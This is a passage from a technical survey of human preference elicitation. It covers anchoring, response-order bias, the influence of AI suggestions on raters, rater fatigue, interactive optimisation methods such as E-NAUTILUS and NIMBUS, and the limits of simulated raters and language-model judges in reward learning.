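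Other ways of asking for weights have a similar problem. In one method, people give the least important criterion 10 points and score the others upwards from there. In another, they give the most important criterion 100 points and score downwards. Rezaei and colleagues found that students choosing a means of transport gave different weights under the two methods. They also cite an earlier test with known true weights, in which both methods made the weights too equal. In the student study, a method with two opposed anchors spread the weights further apart, which would be an improvement if the first two methods had made those weights too equal as well.

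### Starting from a plan nobody wants

Ruiz, Sindhya and colleagues (2015), in *E-NAUTILUS*, take a different approach. Many interactive methods start at a Pareto optimal plan, where any improvement costs something. E-NAUTILUS starts at a point that combines the worst values found among the Pareto optimal plans, so that everything can improve at once. For the bridge, that point is 6 million euros and 60 days. With three steps planned, a session could go like this:

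1. The software picks a few representative Pareto optimal plans and shows the points a third of the way towards each. The engineer likes the one that leads towards 5 million and 45 days, which is now at 5.67 million and 55 days.
2. Plans that are worse than this point on either criterion drop out, which leaves those costing between 4.33 and 5.67 million. The software shows points halfway towards representatives of these. The engineer heads for 5.33 million and 40 days, and gets to 5.5 million and 47.5 days.
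3. The last step goes all the way to an actual plan costing between 4.83 and 5.5 million. The engineer picks 5.17 million and 42.5 days.

With *t* steps left, the next point is

((*t* − 1)/*t*) × current point + (1/*t*) × representative plan.

At every step the cost falls and the closure gets shorter. Ruiz and colleagues prove that each chosen point dominates the one before it. The software computes the Pareto optimal plans before the session, so the engineer doesn't have to wait between steps.

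This addresses loss aversion directly, since nothing has to be given up. It is less clear whether it also addresses anchoring. The engineer can add or drop steps along the way, but can't end the search near the starting point, because the last step always goes to one of the plans computed beforehand. After the first step, however, plans A and B are out of reach, and the engineer can get them back only by returning to a worse point. Someone who sets off in a direction by chance may therefore stay with it. Ruiz and colleagues demonstrate the method on energy savings in a power plant, but measuring anchoring would require varying the starting point, as Buchanan and Corner did.

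### The response shown first

A rater who picks the better of two texts has no number to adjust, so the anchoring error in trade-off weights can't arise in the same way. It could arise when raters score a response from 1 to 100 or move a slider. In pairwise comparisons, anything that makes one response's merits easier to notice could still act as an anchor. The simplest candidate is the position in which a response is shown.

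Position affects what people choose. Wu describes an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position as a reason. But because the stockings were identical, we can infer little from the ratio about raters comparing a good answer with a bad one.

Recent measurements mostly concern language models that judge responses in place of people:

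- In *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), a language model's agreement with human labels rose from 63.0% to 69.3% when the response people had preferred moved from first to second place.
- *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examines 27 runs in which language models chose between texts. Order decided between 8% and 84% of the items, with a median of 40%.
- In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), one judge scored 75.8 on a benchmark with the responses in their original order and 29.6 with every pair reversed.
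- The effect was small in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), where judges ranked five responses. Each position came first between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, close to the 20% expected without bias.

In these figures, the effect varies enough between AI judges that developers have to measure it for the judges they use. The figures are not estimates of the effect in people.

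The usual remedy is to randomise the order of the responses, as *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) did for its three human annotators. Suppose one response is better by 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale, and position adds a fixed amount to whichever response comes first.

| Advantage of coming first | Better response chosen when first | Better response chosen when second | Average | Difference inferred from the average |
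|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 82% | 62% | 72% | 0.94 |
| 2 | 95% | 27% | 61% | 0.45 |

Randomizing the order works because each response gets the advantage of position half the time, so neither gains on average. The better response still wins, but by a smaller margin. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) describes the same effect in AI models, where balancing the order removes the bias but pulls scores towards 50% and makes them less precise.

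Developers can recover the lost difference if they record the order in which the responses appeared. In the last row, the log-odds of choosing the better response are 3 when it comes first and −1 when it comes second. The average of these is 1, which is the true difference. *LLMAdBench* (2026) estimates this kind of order term for AI judges.

The table also shows why an advantage matters most in close comparisons. An advantage of 0.5 raises an option's chance of being chosen from 50% to 62% when the two options are tied, but only from 95% to 97% when it is already ahead by 3. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports the same pattern in AI judges, whose position bias is strongest when two responses are similar in quality.

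Response order needs to be randomised in the test as well as in the training data. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes a preference evaluator that seemed to reach 94.9% accuracy. The researchers had trained it with the responses in random order but tested it with the preferred response always first. In 75.8% of pairs, it chose whichever response came first. With a random order in the test, its accuracy would have been between 57% and 65%, depending on the stage of training.

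### Suggestions that every rater sees

Suppose that two responses are equally good and the labelling software has already ticked one of them. If the tick adds 1 to that response's value, 73% of raters choose it whether it comes first or second. Randomizing the order doesn't reduce this bias because the tick moves with the response. Hiring more raters only makes the estimate of 73% more precise, and the reward model learns a difference that the software created.

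In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how strongly such suggestions can influence people. They had 410 people label quotes from community conversations with themes such as mistrust of vaccines, five people to a quote. When people couldn't see GPT-4's proposed labels, a majority of the five chose 40% of them. When people could see them, that rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the software displayed them. The share of proposed labels that all five chose rose from 8% to 38% when the software highlighted them in advance. The suggestions didn't save time, although people felt more confident.

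People were at least partly following whichever model's suggestions they saw, not just being reminded of themes they had overlooked. A separate group saw suggestions from another model, Llama, and moved towards Llama's labels instead. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, each model's agreement with the people who had seen its suggestions was 0.79, up from 0.47 for GPT-4 and 0.44 for Llama, while the two models' labels agreed with each other at only 0.62. Suggestions also changed which themes looked common. People labelled only 4 of the 200 quotes as mentioning data-based decisions when unaided, compared with 19 when they saw GPT-4's suggestions.

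Labelling themes is a different task from stating a preference, but both leave room for judgment. Agreement between raters rose here because they had all seen the same suggestion, which undermines the common practice of treating agreement as a sign of quality.

On factual questions, researchers can distinguish useful help from anchoring because they know when a suggestion is wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had raters check sentences written by Google's Gemini, with different kinds of help from an AI fact-checker. The results below are for 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was unsure.

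| Help shown to the rater | Rater's accuracy when the AI was right | Rater's accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly below unaided raters |
| Two opposed cases, one for each verdict | No significant change | No significant change |

Quotations helped raters when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, so raters seem to have learned from them. The AI's verdict with its reasoning helped more when it was right but misled raters when it was wrong. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises the same concern about showing raters model-written critiques, since a persuasive explanation may lead them simply to defer to it. In a later round, when the raters had become much better at the task, the quotations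 no longer helped, and the full set of aids, including the verdict and confidence score, made them less accurate than working alone.

Guidelines can anchor raters more subtly. If they illustrate a good answer with a neat bulleted list, raters may come to prefer lists in general. Developers want raters to learn from the example, but they probably don't want to teach this preference. Because all raters read the same guidelines, the effect would look like a genuine shared preference.

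The previous items could also affect a rater's judgment, since an ordinary answer looks better after two terrible ones. Shuffling the items for each rater spreads this effect across all pairs. When software selects each pair based on earlier judgments, the order is no longer random, so developers should at least shuffle the pairs within each batch.

### Which remedies carry over

Randomizing the order of the options works better in reward learning than with a single decision maker like the bridge engineer. Over thousands of answers, the advantage of being shown first evens out, but in a session of ten questions, one option may come first seven times by chance. An analyst working with one person does better to show the important pairs in both orders.

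Opposed anchors carry over less well. Sun and colleagues warn that an implausible counter-anchor can make people overcorrect, and that extra anchors add mental effort. The two cases with opposed anchors in Jain and colleagues' experiment are consistent with one anchor balancing another, but they removed the benefit of the AI's help along with the harm. Raters may just have ignored the anchors.

It seems better to balance anchors across raters than within a single rater. If half the raters see a tick on one response and half see it on the other, the example above gives 73% and 27%, which average to 50%. The gap between the two groups also measures how strong the anchor is. Developers could similarly give different groups different examples in the guidelines, or start a slider at random positions.

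The engineer can test whether the starting point matters by running one search from plan A and another from plan B. If both end near the same plan, the starting point probably had little influence. This test doesn't apply when raters compare two finished texts, because they aren't searching. If raters edit a draft instead, different raters could start from different drafts. E-NAUTILUS is even harder to adapt, because it needs measured criteria to find the worst values and improve them all at once.

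The easiest remedy is to leave out suggestions that aren't needed. When a suggestion is needed, raters can commit to an answer before seeing it, which earlier research cited by Jain and colleagues found can reduce over-reliance. Developers could then compare raters' answers from before and after the suggestion to see how often they change their minds, and whether they do so more often when the suggestion is right.

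## Fatigue, mental effort and stopping early

Most remedies for contradictions and anchors, such as repeating a pair or running a second search from another starting plan, require people to answer more questions. People who are asked too many may answer carelessly or leave. Three terms are easy to confuse here. Cognitive load is the mental effort a task demands while someone is doing it. Fatigue is the decline in effort or answer quality as the number of queries grows. Early stopping means ending a search while a better plan is still within reach.

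Fatigue, mental effort and stopping early can each occur without the others. The bridge engineer may find the first question hard while still fresh. A hundred easy questions may tire the engineer even though none is demanding. An alert engineer may stop after two rounds because the current plan looks good enough.

### Three methods tried on 164 students

Afsar, Silvennoinen and colleagues (2024), in *An experimental design for comparing interactive methods based on their desirable properties*, measured effort, tiredness and confidence separately. Economics and business students in Málaga, 19 years old on average, looked for the best balance between economic, environmental and social goals. Each student used one of three methods, which ask for different things in each round:

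| Method | What the user does | An answer about the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| E-NAUTILUS | Picks one of several points that improve on the present one in every respect | "The one at 5.67 million and 55 days" |
| Reference point method | States a desired value for every criterion | "5 million and 40 days" |
| NIMBUS | Says how each criterion of the current plan should change | "Cut the closure to 40 days; the cost may rise to 5.5 million" |

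The reference point method returns one more plan than there are criteria for each request, so the students saw four plans at a time. In NIMBUS, the user puts each criterion into one of five classes: improve it, improve it up to a stated level, keep it as it is, let it worsen down to a stated limit, or let it change freely. The user must ask for at least one criterion to improve and let at least one get worse, because every plan offered is Pareto optimal.

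Afterwards the students rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

| | E-NAUTILUS | Reference point method | NIMBUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 64 | 56 | 44 |
| "I had to work hard" | 3.84 | 4.60 | 4.27 |
| "I felt tired" | 2.95 | 4.25 | 4.34 |
| "It took too many iterations" | 3.21 | 4.23 | 4.37 |
| "The solution I found is the best one" | 4.33 | 4.28 | 5.05 |
| "I am satisfied with the solution" | 5.14 | 4.81 | 5.68 |
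| Average time in seconds | 966 | 813 | 844 |

The three methods differed significantly on all five statements. Afsar and colleagues made 30 comparisons, of which 13 were significant; chance alone would produce one or two. The difference in tiredness is the best supported. The evidence on effort is less clear than it appears from the table, because the groups did not differ significantly on frustration or on the statement that the task required a lot of mental activity.

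### Why effort, time and confidence come apart

E-NAUTILUS users took the longest but felt the least tired. They took longer partly because they went through more rounds. All of them reached the fourth round, while about 45% of NIMBUS users and 36% of reference point users did not. But in each round they only had to pick the most attractive of a few points, every choice brought an improvement, and they knew from the start how many rounds to expect.

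The time difference is also less certain than the difference in tiredness. The software recorded only total time, including the questionnaire, and students who reached the fourth round had to answer three extra questions, one of them in writing. Judging by the spread of the times, chance could explain the gap between E-NAUTILUS and NIMBUS, but not the gap between E-NAUTILUS and the reference point method.

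Users of the reference point method name the values they would like, but they have to guess which ones will lead to a good plan, so the method is harder than it looks. After the first round, reference point users gave an average of 4.05 to the statement that the results reflected their preferences well, compared with 4.97 for E-NAUTILUS and 5.34 for NIMBUS. Repeatedly adjusting requests is tiring when the results don't seem to follow them.

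NIMBUS users could see how a plan changed when they asked for a particular improvement. Afsar and colleagues think that this fine-tuning made users more confident. Users also saw what they had to give up for each improvement, which may explain why the method felt more tiring. 43% of NIMBUS users started over at least once, compared with 18% of reference point users and 9% of E-NAUTILUS users. Some NIMBUS users may not have understood which classifications were allowed.

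The experiment did not check whether NIMBUS users had found better plans, so their confidence does not show that they had. Someone who has worked through many trade-offs may have good reasons to be confident, or may just want the work to have been worthwhile. The students also had little personal stake in the result, and each method had its own session, so the groups could have differed in ways other than the method.

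Afsar and colleagues suggest using E-NAUTILUS to explore and then NIMBUS to settle on a plan. That seems sensible, though they haven't tested the switch yet. Their reasoning also shows why less cognitive load isn't always better. Effort caused by a confusing screen is wasted, but the engineer needs to make the effort to understand the problem in order to defend the plan later.

### Tiredness or reluctance to accept losses

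The Helsinki students who chose washing machines and homes stopped after about two rounds. Korhonen and colleagues had not expected them to stop so soon, and attributed both the early stopping and the reversals to loss aversion.

Suppose the bridge engineer starts at 5 million euros and 45 days of closure, and values each day avoided at 100,000 euros. Every further 100,000 euros shortens the closure by a day and a half, which is worth 150,000, so the engineer should continue all the way to plan B. But if losses count twice as much as gains, spending the extra 100,000 feels like losing 200,000, and the engineer stays at the starting point. The engineer won't move towards plan A either, because saving 100,000 euros adds a day and a half of closure, which feels like losing 300,000.

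A tired engineer would instead move towards plan B for several rounds and give up before reaching it. That doesn't fit the students in Helsinki very well, because two rounds are hardly enough to tire anyone. They also took slightly more rounds over the homes, which came second, though they probably cared more about the homes.

The reasons people give for stopping don't settle whether tiredness made them stop. In the Málaga experiment, 130 of the 164 students wrote that they had found a satisfactory solution. Another 8, all using E-NAUTILUS, had completed the planned number of rounds. The remaining 26, including 16 of the 56 reference point users, mostly could not get the result they wanted or had trouble with the method. Tiredness was not a separate category, but a tired person may settle for a plan and call it satisfactory. E-NAUTILUS users also had reasons to keep going, since their method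 avoided losses, tired them less and had a fixed number of rounds.

A better test would vary one cause at a time. A break should make tired people continue, but it should not change how they feel about a loss. The software could also do the remaining work itself and offer the engineer a finished plan B in exchange for the current plan. A tired engineer who values a day at 100,000 euros should accept, since that takes only one more answer, while an engineer who hates losses should refuse. If an engineer who refused plan B chooses it a week later, when neither plan is presented as the current one, the refusal probably came from the reference point.

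The remedy for stopping early depends on the cause. Shorter sessions and easier questions help with tiredness, but they would not help an engineer who stops in the first round because every move involves a loss.

### How many questions, and when

If people can give only a limited number of good answers, an analyst needs to know when to ask for them. Marquis, Gel and colleagues (2015) studied this in *Impact of Number of Interactions, Different Interaction Patterns, and Human Inconsistencies*. Their method uses an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of solutions and repeatedly combines and alters the better ones. From time to time, the decision maker sees six solutions and picks the best and the worst.

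They varied how many of these questions they asked and whether most came early in the run, in the middle, late, or at both ends. The test problems had two to four criteria and included scheduling and choosing where to build facilities. They simulated the person's answers with either a weighted sum or a Chebyshev function, which judges a solution by its largest shortfall.

A reasonable number of questions was enough to get very good or even nearly optimal solutions. Minor inconsistencies in the answers did little harm, and the timing of the questions mattered surprisingly little. An analyst could therefore ask while the person is fresh, or wait until the algorithm has produced solutions worth looking at. But the answers came from a formula, which does not get tired, so the result does not show that a person's thirtieth answer would be as good as the third.

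### Do raters get worse during a session?

Raters get faster as they work. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had people rate 20 pairs of chatbot responses, either as text or as audio. According to their fitted trend, text raters spent over 40% less time on the last pair than on the first. The average ratings did not drift, which the researchers interpret as a sign that raters became more efficient rather than put in less effort. This is plausible, but a rater who moved the slider at random around the same average would also show no drift.

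Of the 106 recruits, 12 failed an attention check by preferring a nonsensical response. The check came at the beginning, so these raters were careless from the start rather than tired by the task.

*Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) found no change over a session either. Its judges, asked which of two documents a human had written, chose the control document 45.9% of the time in the early part of the session, 45.7% in the middle and 46.0% in the late part. But guessing would give 50%, so even judges who had stopped reading would have shifted these figures by only about four points.

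Accuracy is easier to track when every item has a known answer. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines a dataset in which 2,571 crowd workers each labelled 200 simple images, with an average accuracy of 94.9%. Only 18 workers lost more than ten percentage points between the first and second half of their images. One worker's accuracy dropped to about 15% for some twenty images and then recovered, which looks more like distraction than fatigue. However, naming the object in a picture takes much less effort than comparing two essays, so this result may not hold for preference judgments.

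The decline can be larger over a longer campaign. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students who labelled about 3,500 tweets in Setswana as positive, negative or neutral. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two of them also increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, as people do when they work without thinking.

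The timing of the work fits the data better than fatigue does. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three students labelled within one minute of each other, and 0.65 on tweets they labelled more than a day apart. The later batches coincided with tests and deadlines, when the students spread their work over many days. Neither speed nor tweet length predicted agreement. The near-perfect agreement within the same minute might also mean that the students were sitting together and talking, in which case the early figures were too high.

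Choice experiments, in which people repeatedly choose between described products or treatments, have a longer record on fatigue, with mixed results. *Discrete choice experiments*, a guide to the method, reports some evidence that answers become noisier and more people drop out as the number of comparisons approaches 20. The first few answers can also be noisy, because people are still learning the task. *Testing a discrete choice experiment including duration to value health states* found more random variation towards the end of its experiment. But *How Much Credence Does It Take?* cites a review of five datasets that found no fatigue.

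Learning makes answers more consistent and fatigue makes them less so, so each can hide the other. *Valuing informal carers' quality of life using best-worst scaling* gives people the same four tasks twice, which separates the effect of practice from differences between questions. A change in the preferences themselves is harder to interpret. Over 12 choices in *Balancing the rota*, nurses became more averse to losing whole weekends off, perhaps because they were tired or had realised how much they cared about weekends.

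### Long responses and hard comparisons

Difficult comparisons can harm people's judgments more than a long session does. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), people compared pieces of AI-written code and explanation on seven qualities from an imagined user's point of view. They found this exhausting, and several admitted skimming long responses and relying on rules of thumb. Two people agreed 94% of the time on the original prompts, but 40% of the time on prompts with added personal requirements, which were longer and produced longer responses. The samples were small and the longer prompts also required more imagination, so the drop can't all be attributed to length.

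Comparisons also become harder when the options are similar. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that experts agreed much less about six AI systems, several of them close in quality, than about three that were clearly different. Response times may not reveal this difficulty. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), time spent on the task barely correlated with accuracy, and accuracy on one confusing table dropped to 21%. The study concludes that task difficulty may have limited people's performance more than a lack of motivation did.

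Instructions also add to mental effort. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tried to teach people to judge behaviour by how far it fell short of the best possible. People managed this in the setting where they were taught, but when they also had to learn a new setting, the teaching no longer influenced their answers. An easier rule still worked in the new setting. The researchers suspect that learning the new setting while applying the demanding rule was too much.

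Raters who can't or won't read everything can use length as a shortcut. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), the medical answers that won comparisons were systematically longer but not safer. That alone doesn't show that raters skimmed, since they may believe longer answers are more thorough. Broukhim and colleagues found that longer responses got higher ratings in both their text and audio groups, but the effect was about 40% larger for text. People in the audio group had to listen to each response in full at least once, so skimming may play a part in the preference for longer responses.

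### The effort of comparisons, ratings and rankings

Developers often choose comparisons because they are easier to make than scores. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with 51 lawyers and legal documents that a language model had written at three levels of quality. Scoring a document against a list of criteria took a median of 4.73 minutes, and comparing two documents took 1.92. Comparisons also put the better document first more often, 66.9% of the time, against 54.2% for scoring.

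However, the better documents were usually longer. Yang and colleagues had some of the weaker documents rewritten to be longer than the better ones, and estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. Without that part, the lawyers would have chosen the better document only about 56% of the time. Thorough legal documents may have to be longer, so favoring length isn't necessarily a bias. But comparisons may have saved time partly because lawyers judged by length.

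The time per answer can also mislead, because the number of comparisons grows faster than the number of scores as items are added. Three documents need three scores or three comparisons, but ten need ten scores or, if every pair is compared, 45 comparisons. At the lawyers' speeds, the ten scores would take 47 minutes and the 45 comparisons 86 minutes. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judging paintings needed roughly as long for a rating as for a comparison, but the ratings took 7 hours in total and the comparisons took 108 hours.

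Some people can't make a large number of comparisons. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, asked ten adults with paralysis how an assistive robot should behave. Comparing every pair would have taken 153 answers. The participants made about 41 in half an hour before the researchers stopped them to prevent extreme fatigue. A questionnaire took just over four minutes. Describing their wishes in their own words took more than six, but as with E-NAUTILUS, the participants rated the slower method as less mentally and physically demanding.

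A compromise is to get several comparisons from one look at the options. If a rater names the best and worst of four responses, that settles five of the six pairs, because the best beats the other three and the worst loses to the remaining two. With six responses, as in the study by Marquis and colleagues, the same two choices settle nine of fifteen pairs. The rater still has to read all the responses, so this saves less effort with long texts than with images.

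*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) let ten experts compare groups of simulated behaviours. After 21 minutes of feedback, systems trained this way earned 61% more reward on average than those trained with pairwise comparisons. But the group method did better in only seven of the ten sessions, which could easily happen by chance.

Researchers have little evidence on which format tires raters fastest. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports that quality declined by 0.08 an hour with a choice between two responses, 0.06 with a five-point scale, and 0.03 with its own format, which also records hesitation. With five people per format, one careless person could have produced these differences.

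### Raters who cannot afford to stop

When the engineer gets tired, the session can end, and the worst result is usually a plan that could have been better. A rater paid per item earns nothing by stopping and can continue with less care, giving answers that look the same as any others in the dataset. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), which had workers rate AI responses to tasks from their jobs, discarded and replaced about 43% of the data first collected, for reasons that included repetitive answers, contradictions and very little time spent on a page.

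How much harm this does depends on how tired raters answer. Suppose a short response is correct and a long one is wrong, and attentive raters choose the short one 80% of the time:

| Share of answers from tired raters | Short response chosen if they guess | Short response chosen if they pick the longer one |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% |
| 25% | 72.5% | 60% |
| 50% | 65% | 40% |

When tired raters guess, they shrink the right response's lead but never reverse it. If they all pick the longer response instead, and it is the wrong one, it wins once they supply more than 37.5% of the answers. The language model would then learn to write longer responses.

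Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe this problem for stress and other lasting conditions. They hypothesize that if raters share a workload, their judgments may all shift in the same direction. Most of the public evidence about strain comes from people who moderate harmful content rather than people who rank responses. The hypothesis is hard to test because preference datasets seldom record breaks, workload or time on task.

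Decision makers and raters both find effort burdensome and try to limit it. Loss aversion as an explanation for stopping early applies much less to raters, because a rater who compares two new responses owns neither and gives nothing up by choosing.

Developers can measure fatigue without a better theory of it. They can shuffle the pairs separately for each rater, so that the hard ones don't always come last, and repeat some early pairs near the end of the session. They should also spread questions with known answers over the whole session instead of asking them only at the start. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% would take roughly 700 such answers from early in the session and 700 from late, which 70 raters could supply by answering ten of each. If wrong answers late in the session mostly favour the longer response, the raters have begun to take a shortcut, and the developers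 should shorten the sessions or the responses before collecting more data.

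## Simulated answerers and real people

Many tests of elicitation methods use a program, called a simulated decision maker, to answer the questions. It costs almost nothing and can repeat a session a thousand times. Researchers also know its preferences exactly, so they can measure how far a method's result is from the best option. But the program only makes the mistakes that somebody programmed into it, so these tests can't detect fatigue.

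### Who answered in 48 experiments

In their 2021 survey of interactive methods, Afsar and colleagues found 48 experiments in 45 papers. The answers came from people in 30 experiments, from a value function in 15, and from a more elaborate program in 3. Eighteen of the 30 experiments with people had only one participant, often an author of the paper. In all 16 experiments with people that demonstrated a single method, the authors played the decision maker. These demonstrations show what a session looks like, but they provide little evidence that the method would help anyone else, because the authors know which answers suit it.

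The other 12 experiments had between 5 and 142 participants, mostly students or university staff. Only four included experts in the problem domain. The most recent of the 12 dates from 2003, two decades before the experiment with 164 students in Málaga.

Afsar and colleagues also list 15 properties that a good method should have, but the experiments had measured only seven of them. Eighteen experiments tested whether the method reached the preferred option, but only one measured mental effort and one measured anchoring. None measured whether people felt in control or whether the method kept them from stopping too early. More simulations would only partly fill these gaps because, according to the survey, only people can judge mental effort, control, the user interface and confidence in the result.

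### From fixed value functions to shifting preferences

| Simulated decision maker | How it answers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed value function | Picks the option with the highest value | Slips, anchoring, learning, fatigue |
| S-shaped value function | Does the same, but cares most about changes near a reference level | Learning, fatigue |
| Two-phase program | Requests varied plans first, then similar ones | Reasons for wanting a plan, fatigue |
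| Trained neural networks | Predict which criteria should improve, with some random variation | Anything missing from the formula that produced the training data |

Suppose a program with a fixed value function stands in for the bridge engineer and values a day at 100,000 euros. Plan A is then worth −10 and plan B −9, so the program picks B every time, whichever plan is shown first. It has no natural way to supply aspiration levels, because a value function doesn't specify which unattainable plan to aim for. Eighteen of the surveyed experiments used aspiration levels or similar targets, and none of those replaced the person with a value function. The program also never stops because a plan is good enough. In 27 experiments the session ended when the person was satisfied, but no simulation reproduced this, and simulated sessions usually ended on a technical criterion, such as a fixed number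 of rounds.

López-Ibáñez and Knowles (2015) proposed using machine decision makers to assess interactive methods. Shavarani, López-Ibáñez and Knowles (2021), in *Realistic Utility Functions Prove Difficult for State-of-the-Art Interactive Multiobjective Optimization Algorithms*, gave a machine decision maker an S-shaped value curve based on behavioural economics. On such a curve, cutting the closure from 46 days to 44 might matter more than cutting it from 60 to 55. Two leading methods did not consistently find the preferred option, even with two or three criteria. Good results with simpler value functions may therefore be weak evidence of how a method would work with people.

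People also change their requests as they explore. Afsar, Ruiz and Miettinen (2021), in *Comparing interactive evolutionary multiobjective optimization methods with an artificial decision maker*, imitate this in two phases:

1. The software runs all the methods under comparison with the same amount of computation, pools the plans they find and drops the dominated ones.
2. It divides the range of possible trade-offs into sectors and counts the plans in each.
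3. In the learning phase, the program requests plans from the emptiest sector.
4. After a preset number of rounds, it settles on the fullest sector and makes all further requests there.

The program's final preference therefore depends on where the methods happened to find many plans. A method that finds many plans in one sector helps set the goal that all the methods must then reach. An engineer would instead choose a sector for what its plans offer. The researchers don't claim to cover every human bias, and they recommend the program for finding promising methods that people can then try.

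Yadav and Deb (2026), in *Machine Learning-Based Decision-Maker For Benchmarking Interactive Multi-Criterion Decision-Making Procedures*, replace the person with two neural networks. One predicts which criteria should improve and which may get worse, and the other predicts the limits on those changes. The training data come from a formula with a preset target plan, not from people's answers. To imitate human imprecision, the formula varies each limit at random. If the variation is set to 10%, a wish to cut 10 days could become a wish to cut anywhere from 9 to 11.

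A companion paper, *Interactive Multi-Criterion Decision-Making Following Stochastic Machine Learning-Based Decision-Makers* (2026), points out that this program assumes clear and fixed preferences. A new version draws its requests at random according to predicted probabilities. In one test, it moved the search across a gap between the available plans where the old version had stalled. That is a good reason to add randomness to a search, but it isn't evidence that people vary in the same way.

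### Testing a query rule on its own assumptions

A query rule based on information gain needs an error model to predict how people will answer. If researchers draw the test answers from the same error model, the predictions are right on average, and the query with the largest predicted gain also has the largest expected gain. For any single question, the rule then can't do worse on average than random selection, however real people would answer. Such a test can therefore check whether the gain is computed correctly, but not whether people answer as the error model assumes.

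In the earlier example, where *w* is 0.35 or 0.65, extreme trade-offs confused people, who then chose wrongly 30% of the time. The table shows how often one answer points to the right hypothesis for simulated answerers and for these people.

| Pair | Simulated answers | These people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) or (0, 10) | 95% | 70% |
| (7, 3) or (3, 7) | 77% | 77% |

The rule selects the extreme pair in both cases. That pair beats the moderate pair by 18 percentage points in the simulation but does worse by 7 points with these people. Researchers who measure success by the uncertainty left in the software's estimate won't notice the difference, because the software still computes 95% after each answer.

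The tree search by Wang and colleagues is open to this objection. It assumes Bradley–Terry answers and stable preferences, and it beat other rules on three measures that all describe the uncertainty remaining in its own estimate. A rule that led to confident but wrong estimates would also do well on them. A stricter simulation would draw the answers from a different error model and compare the estimate with the true value function. Even that simulation couldn't show which error model fits people, and the difference can be large, as Zhou and Biyik found with a crowd's answers.

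### Scripted teachers that make mistakes

Reward learning has its own simulated decision makers, called scripted teachers. They compare two clips of a robot's behaviour by adding up a known reward. Earlier studies had tested their methods on teachers that always preferred the clip with the higher total, as Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, point out. Their benchmark added five teachers with one peculiarity each:

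- The stochastic teacher answers according to the Bradley–Terry model.
- The mistaken teacher gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.
- The skipping teacher refuses to answer if neither clip reaches a minimum reward.
- The equal teacher declares a tie if the totals are close.
- The myopic teacher gives each moment 10% less weight than the next, so a moment ten steps before the end counts about a third as much as the last one.

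Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms, one of them an updated version of the method by Christiano and colleagues. Both did fairly well with teachers that made no errors, but often poorly with teachers whose answers were partly random or sometimes wrong. In training a four-legged robot to walk, letting the teacher declare ties or skip queries worked better than having it state a preference on every query.

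The mistaken teacher's error rate stays the same however many pairs it has judged and however hard the pair is. Researchers could easily simulate fatigue by raising the error rate with each query, but they would need data from people to know how fast to raise it. Scripted teachers also answer instantly, which favours rules that select hard pairs because these take no longer to judge than easy ones.

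### Language models in place of raters

Text has no known reward to add up, so researchers often have another model judge it. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues trained language models with up to 7 billion parameters on pairs of responses selected at random or by an active rule. The rule first picked the prompts for which the language model was least certain what to write, then the pairs with the largest estimated difference in reward. Three reward models and several versions of GPT-5 stood in for human raters. The active rule had no consistent advantage over random selection, and each round took about 20 times as long.

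The same model that had labelled the training pairs also judged how often the trained language model beat its earlier version. With the weakest judge, some language models won more than 90% of these comparisons, which on its own would have suggested that training had succeeded, but their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by over ten percentage points.

Active selection did help in one case where training was unstable. When Oh and colleagues trained Google's Gemma-2B for harmlessness using a safety-specific judge, its benchmark accuracy fell by 9.6 points on average with random pairs, because some runs collapsed, but did not fall with selected pairs. They also tested only one active selection rule. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) reports significant gains over random pairs when feedback is scarce, so the benefit may depend on how much feedback is available.

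Reward models give each response a fixed score, so unlike human raters they never contradict themselves. A language model that reads two responses side by side can contradict itself, though not necessarily in the way people do. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, the order of the texts decided a median of 40% of items. At that rate, if researchers randomise the order, half of those choices will go against any preference the judge has, giving an error rate of 20%. By the earlier formula for slips, *e*(1 − *e*), the judgments would then form a cycle for about 16% of sets of three responses. This estimate is rough because it assumes that errors are independent and equally common on all pairs.

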